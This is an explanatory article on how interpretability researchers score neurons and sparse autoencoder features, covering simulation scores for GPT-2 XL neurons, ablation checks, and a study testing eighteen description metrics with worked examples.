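# How scoring metrics decide which parts of a neural network count as interpretable features

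## Units, features and four ways to score them

A neural network turns its input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of intermediate numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those numbers stand for and how the network computes with them. There are too many to inspect by eye. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is tiny by 2026 standards, has 307,200 neurons, and each produces a new number for roughly every word of text. So researchers score the parts of a network and count those with high scores as interpretable.

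Several kinds of score are in use, and they measure different things, so the same part of a network can rank first under one and last under another. This matters because scores have helped to decide which parts researchers study. In the early 2020s much of the field gave up on individual neurons and moved to learned substitutes, and by late 2026 some researchers were moving back. These shifts may partly reflect the scores used rather than the networks themselves.

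### Units, activations and descriptions

A unit is any part of a network that gives one number, called its activation, for each input. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) deliberately use the word broadly in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, to cover a single neuron, a weighted combination of neurons, or a feature learned by another program. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a unit has one activation per token. A thousand tokens therefore produce a list of a thousand activations for each unit, and most scores start from that list.

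The most familiar unit is the neuron. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. A neuron is one hidden unit of the MLP. It multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights, adds them up and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The simplest of these functions, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when its activation is clearly above zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed pattern, called its write direction, by the activation and adds it to the signal that goes on to later layers.

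A description, which many papers call an explanation, is a short statement of what a unit responds to, such as "legal clauses". A language model now usually writes it after seeing passages on which the unit fires strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues say it should be a readable approximation of the function that takes an input to the unit's activation. A description is only a guess until somebody tests it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) split the work into decomposing a network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions, and they criticize the field for often treating hypotheses as conclusions.

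### Why neurons fell out of favour

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether these share a shape using feature visualization, which searches for the image that activates a neuron most strongly. They got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and found no shared shape. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

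Language models seemed to have the same problem. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a very small model, with a single layer of 512 neurons, in which one neuron fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons make it hard to trace a computation. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

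Superposition is a proposed explanation for the observed polysemanticity of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. If so, some neurons must serve more than one concept, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. The idea is geometrically plausible because a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Because these angles are not exact, a concept that is present also produces a little activity along every direction partly aligned with its own. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

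They tested this on toy networks that had to compress five concepts into two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it stored more than two, in directions at an angle to each other. Rarity helps because false readings from different concepts then hardly ever combine. If five directions are spaced evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart, a concept at strength 1 causes a false reading of cos 72°, about 0.31, on each of its two neighbours, and negative readings on the other two, which a ReLU removes. A modest threshold removes the 0.31 as well. But if both neighbours of an absent concept are present at once, the false reading is 0.62, and a threshold high enough to remove that would also remove most of the true signal.

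A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts correctly in A and guesses among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss (prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron ends up with two meanings.

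The explanation has also lost an early backer. In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which the signal of a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. *Zoom In* took the word "superposition" from this circuit. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and Olah misread the circuit, and that no later part of the network recovers the car from the dog neurons in the way the superposition explanation requires.

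### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that cut across neurons, one remedy is to go looking for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to do this from records of one layer's activity. Its encoder takes the layer's activity on a token and computes an activation for each of a large set of new units, usually many more than the layer has neurons. Most of these come out as zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the layer's activity by adding up one fixed direction for each unit that is active:

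x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here x is the layer's activity, one number per neuron; fᵢ(x) is the activation of new unit i; dᵢ is that unit's decoder direction, which has length 1; and b is a constant offset. Training penalises both a poor rebuild and a large total of activation, so the SAE has to trade accuracy against sparsity. Each new unit is an SAE feature. (The literature also uses "feature" for the concept itself, which is why some authors prefer "latent" for the unit.)

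Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on 8 billion samples of activity from their 512-neuron layer, and focused on one with 4,096 features. One of these features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. When they looked for a neuron that also responded to Arabic, they found only one with any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and it had just one such example, so someone inspecting the layer one neuron at a time would have missed the concept.

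The training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewards accurate reconstruction from few active units. It doesn't refer to meaning, so whether those units make sense to people has to be checked separately. Sharkey and colleagues list sparsity among the proxies for interpretability that can break down when training optimizes for them hard enough. It is also not settled that neurons need replacing. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still starts from the problem of polysemantic neurons and treats learned units as the way to avoid it, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

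### The four families of score

Scores of the first kind measure how well a description predicts when a unit fires and how strongly. Usually, a language model reads the description and some text, then guesses the unit's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

Reconstruction scores need no description. They measure how much of the layer's activity would be lost without the unit. Researchers mostly report them for a whole set of units at once. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, replaced the layer's real activity with their SAE's reconstruction and found that the model's predictions kept 79% of the benefit they normally get from that layer. For a single unit, the natural counterpart is the squared error when the reconstruction leaves that unit out.

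Scores based on ablation (switching a unit off) or steering (turning it up) measure how the network's output changes when somebody interferes with the unit. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They also held features at a high value while the model wrote, and the text it produced matched the features' interpretations.

Human rating measures whether a unit makes sense to people. Raters look at inputs on which the unit fires, very often only those that activate it most strongly, and judge whether they fit a description or share a theme. Much effort has gone into automating this, but Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had no metric they trusted more than human rating.

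Feldhus and Kopf (2025) group scoring methods differently, into five families, in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Two of these families, simulation and input-based tests, both measure agreement between a description and activity. Feldhus and Kopf also add a family for semantic similarity and leave out reconstruction, because their survey is about grading descriptions, which reconstruction does not involve.

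### Three units, four orders

An invented example shows how much scores from different families can differ. It uses 1,000 tokens of text and a layer whose units together reconstruct its activity exactly. The example focuses on three units, whose write directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other and to those of all the other units.

Unit A fires at strength 2 on the ten "Monday" tokens and on nothing else. Unit B fires at strength 3 on 500 tokens that no short description covers. Unit C fires at strength 6 on all ten French words in the text and at strength 4 on ten chess moves.

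| Score | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the best single description | 1.0 | 0.2* | 0.83 | A, C, B |
| Squared error added if the unit is dropped | 40 | 4,500 | 520 | B, C, A |
| Increase in loss under ablation | 0* | 0.05* | 0.20* | C, B, A |
| Top ten examples that fit the description | 10 | 2* | 10 | A and C level, then B |

The starred values are stipulations; the others follow from the activations.

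Unit A has a correlation of 1 with "Monday", because it fires on exactly the tokens that "Monday" picks out, always at the same strength. For Unit C, the best single-topic description is "French", which can be written as a list with a 1 for each French word and a 0 for everything else. Unit C's activations average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.714, and the "French" list averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.0995. The token-by-token product of the two lists averages 0.06. Subtracting the product of their averages, 0.001, leaves 0.059, and dividing that by 0.714 × 0.0995 gives a correlation of 0.83. This is fairly high for a description that misses half the tokens on which the unit fires.

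The reconstruction score adds up the squared error that dropping a unit causes on each token. Because the directions are at right angles, the error on each token equals the unit's activation there. The totals are 10 × 2² = 40 for A, 500 × 3² = 4,500 for B, and 10 × 6² + 10 × 4² = 520 for C. Unit B scores highest because it is active on half the tokens. Someone using this score to decide which units to remove to save space would remove Unit A first, even though it is the only one that a single word describes perfectly.

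All the values in the ablation row are stipulated because they can't be computed from activations alone. They depend on how later layers use each unit's direction. Those layers might ignore Unit A's direction entirely, and they might rely heavily on Unit C's even though Unit C is active on only 20 tokens in 1,000.

The last row may be misleading. Unit C ties with Unit A because its ten strongest examples are all French, and the chess moves, at strength 4, start in eleventh place. A rater who saw the top twenty examples would find that only half were French. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to people who see only the top examples. To avoid this, they divided the range from zero to a unit's maximum activation into 11 equal bands and drew examples from each. For Unit C, that sample would include a chess move.

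### Accuracy, coherence and use

Much of the disagreement between scores goes away if we ask separately whether a unit's description is accurate, whether the unit is coherent, and whether the network uses the unit.

Accuracy measures how well a description fits a unit, so it depends on both. Changing Unit C's description from "French" to "French or chess moves" raises the correlation from 0.83 to 0.98, even though the unit itself hasn't changed. The correlation stays below 1 because the unit responds more strongly to French than to chess, which the description doesn't mention. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing descriptions, explicitly allows a unit that responds to entirely unrelated topics to count as well described, as long as the description names them all. For the same reason, Unit B's score of 0.2 may mean that the unit is muddled, or only that nobody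 has found the right description yet.

Coherence is a property of the unit alone, and a good description score is weak evidence for it. Puri and colleagues checked this on neurons from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which earlier work had published descriptions. They compared the tenth of their sample with the best simulation scores (the correlation measure described above) with the whole sample. The top tenth scored slightly lower on purity, which measures how exclusively a unit's strong activations belong to the described concept. The researchers think one likely reason is that the model that wrote those descriptions had been tuned to get good simulation scores.

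*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that coherence also depends on what counts as a single concept. One could argue that Unit C is coherent because chess players use French terms such as "en passant" and "j'adoube". That is a stretch, but real cases can be harder to judge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron that is active in a prompt about a password cracker and in another about who wrote a Gospel. The neuron looks incoherent if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the token "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist.

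An accurate description and a coherent set of examples can't show whether the network uses a unit, because that is a causal question. Unit A has both, but its ablation effect is zero. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes the same point about SAEs trained on artificial data, where the experimenter knows the true concepts. Even when every SAE feature it checks points at a true concept, the match is still only a correlation. A measured effect of zero can also come from the test rather than the network. The paper's first steering test gave exactly 0.0 for a feature that did have an effect, because it pushed the feature in the wrong direction and a ReLU cut the effect off.

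Averaging the scores hides the difference between a feature that only responds to a concept and one that also affects what the model writes. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for SAE features, takes the mean of three scores: how prominently a feature activates on texts about the target concept, how well it separates those texts from others, and how far steering with it changes the model's writing. A feature that scored 90, 90 and 0 would average 60, the same as one that scored 60 on all three, even though steering with the first has no effect on the model's writing.

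## GPT-2 neurons scored by how well a description predicts their activity

In May 2023 OpenAI published a description and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Until then, researchers had mostly described neurons by hand, a few at a time. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write the descriptions. There were too many to check by eye, so they devised an automatic grade, the simulation score. The score is still used today. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) computes it for SAE features, using Google's Gemini Flash to predict their activity from the descriptions.

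### Describe, simulate, correlate

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons in each. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data through it and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, the team took the five excerpts with the highest activation on any one token and gave GPT-4 a list of their tokens, each with its activation. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to.

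The second step tests the description on new excerpts. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, uses the description to predict each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Correlation doesn't depend on the units of measurement, so the simulator only has to get the pattern right. For example, predictions of 0, 5 and 10 correlate perfectly with real activations of 0, 1 and 2.

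Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random excerpts may not include a clear case of firing. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), the team got round this by scoring each description on ten excerpts, five containing some of the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Oikarinen and colleagues later found that this method, called top-and-random sampling, fails basic sanity checks that plain correlation passes.

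### Low scores for most neurons

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives an average score of 0.15. The score is a correlation, so its square is the share of the variation in a neuron's activity that the predictions can account for. For a score of 0.15, that share is about 2%.

A few neurons scored much higher. In its short announcement of the paper, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI counts over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of all neurons. Cammarata, who started the project, recalled in 2026 that it had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable "by our most generous measure", which is about 5,200 neurons. The cut-off for that measure was probably about 0.7, because Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, a set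 of university class notes on the paper, that a score of 0.718 beats roughly 98.5% of neurons.

Scores were lower in later layers, and most of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons that Lee and colleagues selected were in early layers. Scores were also lower in larger models, which OpenAI suggests may be because later layers are harder to explain.

### Checks against ablation and human preference

To check their descriptions against the model's output, Bills and colleagues also devised a score based on ablation. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, let the rest of the network run, and measured how far its predictions for the next token moved. Then they did the same with the neuron fixed at its average activation. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

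ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the altered network's predicted probabilities differ from the original's. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 if they change them as much as the constant average does. Because the formula divides by the effect of fixing the neuron, the score measures the quality of the description rather than the importance of the neuron, so even a neuron that hardly affects the output can get a perfect score.

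Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, and the team found correlation to be a reasonable proxy, so they mostly used correlation. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports a similar agreement for ResNet-50, an image classifier, where the ablation score rises roughly with the square of the correlation. For small changes, the divergence grows with the squared error in the activation, and well-scaled predictions with a correlation of r have 1 − r² times the squared error of always predicting the average. The ablation score should therefore be close to r², which is about 0.64 for a correlation of 0.8 and about 0.02 for a correlation of 0.15. *Linear Explanations* also notes that most of the GPT-2 descriptions scored very close to 0 on ablation when the excerpts were random, which is about what this rule predicts.

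The team worried that GPT-4 might write descriptions that another copy of GPT-4 could use but a person couldn't understand. They asked people to compare descriptions, and people preferred those with higher simulation scores. So all three measures broadly agreed on which descriptions were better.

### What the score rewards and penalises

Neurons that fire on a particular word or kind of word wherever it appears are the easiest to score well on. A short phrase can name the words, and the simulator can find them without understanding much of the passage. Bills and colleagues compared their descriptions with an even simpler predictor, a table of a neuron's average activation for each token, regardless of context. The comparison helped them find neurons for which context matters, such as one for similes. Early layers probably score well because more of their neurons behave like such a table,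 though not all do. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to the surrounding text.

A neuron that depends on context often gets a description that is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its description is "the word stop". It fires on a fraction q of the tokens that fit the description, always equally strongly, and on nothing else. If those tokens are rare, the correlation on ordinary text is about √q. When one "stop" in nine comes after "don't" or "won't", the score is about 0.33, even though the neuron's behavior is quite simple.

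Descriptions that are too narrow also lose points, as "French" did for the invented Unit C. If a neuron responds equally to k equally rare triggers and the description names only one, the correlation is about 1/√k, or 0.5 for four triggers. The method called for short descriptions, which left little room to name every trigger. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's behaviour into components before describing it, and gets higher correlations than methods that write one summary in a single pass.

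Some neurons are easier to explain by the token that comes next. Cammarata describes a neuron in a later model that responds to the Titanic and also seems to fire in unrelated places. In many of those places, the next word is "boat", but the tool that flagged them as unrelated used only the preceding text. OpenAI warns of a similar problem with its own method in its announcement. A neuron that fires on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences. The description "full stops" would score well in both cases but would not distinguish them.

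### The same unit in different texts

The describing model sees only a neuron's strongest examples, and these depend on which texts the researchers search. Two years earlier, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had shown in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that such examples can mislead. They ran 624,712 sentences through Google's language model BERT. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's last layer summarizes each sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a unit.

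Unit 221 looked simple in any one collection. On Quora, its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was random or made up of a unit's top examples. Both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets from units, compared with 14% of the 29 random sets. But units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers. Finding a pattern in a unit's top ten sentences therefore did not show that the unit was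 special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mostly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together and each collection in its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other, and so similar, but they will differ from one collection to the next.

This is a strong argument against inferring a unit's meaning from ten examples from one source, but it is weaker when applied to GPT-2's neurons. GPT-2's neurons are hidden units of an MLP, each with its own nonlinear function, while the BERT units are entries in a layer's output, so concepts are less likely to line up with the BERT units. The OpenAI team also used GPT-2's own training data, which is broader than a set of Quora questions. But their held-out excerpts came from the same data, and OpenAI warned that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly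 on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Errors among the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8, which should have been the most reliable. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them in sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the description.

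The neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted its description (precision), and 50% of the phrases on which it fired fitted the description (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron described as responding to four-digit years fired on "1959" in one sentence but not on "2003" in another.

A description can get a simulation score of 0.8 despite so many errors because of how the team chose the excerpts. In an example from the paper, a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction n of all excerpts contain it, the chance of catching the mistake is 1 − (1 − n)⁵, or about 5n when n is small. If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, the wrong description gets a perfect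 score about 99.5% of the time. EleutherAI, a research group that builds tools for describing units, also objects that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision.

The test behind these error rates is somewhat strict, because it counts any activation above zero as firing, while correlation gives most weight to strong activations. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score. This is limited evidence against the simulation score, because every description in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate with F1.

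Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons do what their descriptions suggest. In their illustration, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They take a neuron's activation from a run with the year 2000 and insert it into the run with 2023. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran this test on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, swapping increasingly large groups of neurons, starting with those whose relevant descriptions had the highest scores.

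On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than the same number of random ones. The exception was neurons described as responding to numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts had much larger effects, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. So some neurons did carry these concepts, but the description scores were a poor way to find them. Swapping a single neuron never changed the answer, which the researchers take as a reason to doubt that individual neurons are the right units. The same result would also occur if hundreds of coherent neurons each contributed a small part of the effect.

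### Better descriptions of neurons

Later work showed that a score can depend on how the description is produced. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and activations with plain text followed by a list of the strongest tokens. When GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, but the format made no significant difference with GPT-4.

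In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative as well as positive activations, so the researchers described the two sides separately. For example, one neuron's most negative examples concern the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive ones mention the east. For each side, they generated 25 candidate descriptions, scored them all and kept the best. They also trained a small model to act as the simulator, which made this affordable, at about $0.046 per neuron.

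In one example, a single neuron has five candidate descriptions. The vague "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. If the pipeline had stopped at the vague description, the neuron would have looked uninterpretable.

On neurons that the researchers also described by hand, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-2's 0.15, because the network was different, the scoring excerpts were the 20 strongest plus 5 random ones, and the researchers had trained the simulator partly on descriptions that an earlier version had scored highly. Choosing the best of many candidates also favours descriptions that happen to suit the simulator. Puri and colleagues were studying these same descriptions when they found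 that the neurons with the highest simulation scores were slightly less pure than the rest.

### Whether a low score counts against neurons

The 2023 scores became part of the case against treating neurons as the units of interpretation. Cammarata lists the 1.7% with other early results that made language-model neurons look illegible, and Huang and colleagues thought it likely that the important structure was spread across many neurons. The scores support that conclusion only if the method would have found what a neuron did whenever it did one intelligible thing. OpenAI didn't assume this. It wrote in its announcement that neurons might represent many concepts, or single concepts that people have no words for. It added that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that the team had found many interesting ones that GPT-4 didn't understand.

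The neuron with scores of 0.01 and 0.86 shows that the assumption can fail badly in a single case. A correct description also scores poorly if the simulator can't apply it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) says that the judging model's abilities limit all such scores, but that comparisons between sets of units should be more robust than the absolute values.

The scores of human-written descriptions in the 2023 study are better evidence for the assumption than the low average alone. These descriptions scored higher than GPT-4's but still low, so GPT-4's poor writing can't be the whole explanation. However, people's descriptions also had to be short and pass through the simulator, which could have lowered their scores too.

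Bills and colleagues made the most direct comparison between neurons and other units in the same study. Starting from random directions in layer 10, they alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it so that its activations matched the simulator's predictions more closely. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This gap is weaker evidence for replacing neurons than it appears, because the search adjusted each direction to suit its description while the neurons stayed fixed. The search also didn't require the network to use the directions it found. The result shows that layer 10 contains directions that are easy to describe, which could be true whether or not its neurons are coherent.

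The low scores show only that, in 2023, neither GPT-4 nor people could write short descriptions that let a simulator predict the activity of most GPT-2 XL neurons. Those neurons could mix unrelated concepts, or they could each do one thing that depends on context or on the next token. Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neurons in a much newer model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job if each neuron's positive and negative sides are counted separately. Because both the network and the method changed, we can't infer from that figure how many of GPT-2's neurons the original score misjudged.

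## Eighteen description scores tested on neurons of known meaning

The OpenAI team scored its GPT-2 descriptions by correlation, on a mixture of top and random excerpts. Other researchers have used other formulas and samples, often without giving a reason. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues collected the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies, wrote them as 18 metrics (scoring formulas), and tested the metrics. They took a correct or best-fitting description of each neuron, made it worse in a controlled way, and checked whether the score fell, a test that only five of the 18 metrics passed.

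### A unit and its description as two lists

Every metric in the study compares a unit's activation on each input with a label for whether the described concept is present, usually 1 or 0. The labels can come from human raters, a labelled dataset or a language model. So a study in which people look at photographs and one in which GPT-4 predicts activations make the same kind of comparison, with different labels and a different formula.

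Several of the formulas need a yes or no for each activation, so researchers choose a cut-off and count everything above it as active. If A is the set of inputs on which the unit is active and C is the set of inputs that contain the concept, then:

recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|

precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|

intersection over union (IoU) = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

The bars mean "the number of inputs in". Recall is the share of active inputs that contain the concept, and precision is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the unit is active. IoU is the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in at least one. These definitions treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity. Some papers instead treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the names of recall and precision. For example, a 2015 study by Bolei Zhou and colleagues uses "precision" for what is called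 recall here.

Pearson correlation, the formula behind the simulation score, needs no cut-off:

correlation = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (n σₐ σ꜀)

Here aᵢ and cᵢ are the two numbers for input i, ā and c̄ are the averages of the lists, σₐ and σ꜀ are their standard deviations, and n is the number of inputs.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. The test set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

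| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because every image on which the neuron fires shows an animal. The neuron doesn't fire on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo, but those images don't affect recall. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because the neuron fires on every dog and every cat, and the pets that each description leaves out don't affect precision. Of recall, precision and IoU, only IoU singles out "pet". Correlation also puts "pet" first, with 1 against 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". Correlation is undefined for "animal" because that description fits every input and so doesn't vary.

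### Rating top examples measures recall

Researchers very often check a vision neuron's description by showing people the images that activate it most and asking whether the description fits. The raters see only images in A, and the score is the share they place in C, which is |A ∩ C| / |A|. A perfectly accurate rater would therefore give "animal" a perfect score for the pets neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues think this contributed to the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, since those researchers also looked only at the top examples.

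Top examples also cover little of what a neuron does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that the highest range of activations accounts for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs.

The method is popular largely because it is cheap. Recall needs labels only for the inputs that activate the neuron, while correlation needs them for all inputs. A follow-up paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), estimated that labelling the whole validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, would cost about $600 for a single neuron and description, with three raters per image.

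Recall is also less affected by rater errors, which occurred about 13% of the time in the follow-up's trial. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 50 images of one ImageNet class, out of 50,000, and its description is correct. If a rater with that error rate labelled only those 50 images, recall would be about 0.87. If the same rater labelled all 50,000, they would correctly mark about 43 images as matching the description and wrongly mark about 6,500, and the correlation would be about 0.07 instead of 1. So a low correlation based on raw human labels may reflect rater errors more than a flaw in the description.

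### Deleting and adding labels

The two sanity checks change the concept's labels rather than the description's wording. In the missing-labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues deleted each label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added labels to random inputs, roughly doubling the total, which imitates a description that is too broad. A correct description should lose points in both tests. They counted a drop in score only if it exceeded 0.001 on a scale where the metric's full range is 1.

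They ran the tests on eight sets of units from image classifiers, a bird-recognition model, a probe trained to detect bird attributes, and two sizes of GPT-2. Four sets were final-layer neurons, each standing for one possible answer, such as an ImageNet class or a particular next token. Two more were units trained to detect labelled bird attributes, so the correct descriptions are known for six of the sets. The other two were hidden neurons from image classifiers. They also simulated ideal neurons that matched their concept perfectly and fired on anything from half of all inputs to one in 10,000. To pass, a metric's score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on both the real neurons (averaged over the eight sets) and the simulated ones.

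The results for real neurons include the following six metrics. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages. AUC is the chance that a random active input has a higher concept value than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. AUPRC averages precision over different cut-offs for the concept values. Mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on those without. Spearman correlation is correlation computed on ranks instead of the original values.

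| Metric | Score fell with half the labels deleted | Score fell with the labels doubled | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes both |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes both |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes both |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes both |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes both |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | broad descriptions |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | broad descriptions |
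| Top-and-random correlation | 87.8% | 60.3% | broad descriptions |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | narrow descriptions |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | narrow descriptions |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | any description of a rare unit |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | units that fire often |

Recall can't fall in the extra-labels test, because adding labels never removes a match. In the missing-labels test, deleting labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so on real neurons it rises or falls by chance, and a rate of falling near 50% means that the metric detects nothing. On the simulated neurons, precision fell 0% of the time because it starts at exactly 1 and stays there.

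These biases make some kinds of unit look better explained than others. A neuron that fires only on flying birds has perfect recall when described as "birds", so recall does not show that the neuron depends on context. A neuron that fires on both cats and cars has perfect precision when described as "cats", so precision does not show the second meaning. A study could therefore make polysemantic neurons look monosemantic just by reporting precision.

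F1 and IoU always rank descriptions in the same order, since F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so the five passing metrics amount to four. Both passed overall, but on the final layer of a scene classifier they fell for only 57% of neurons when half the labels were removed. The activation cut-off may explain this. If it counts far fewer inputs as active than contain the concept, the union of A and C is almost the same as C, and IoU nearly equals precision. Correlation and cosine similarity are the only metrics that exceeded 90% in both tests on all eight sets.

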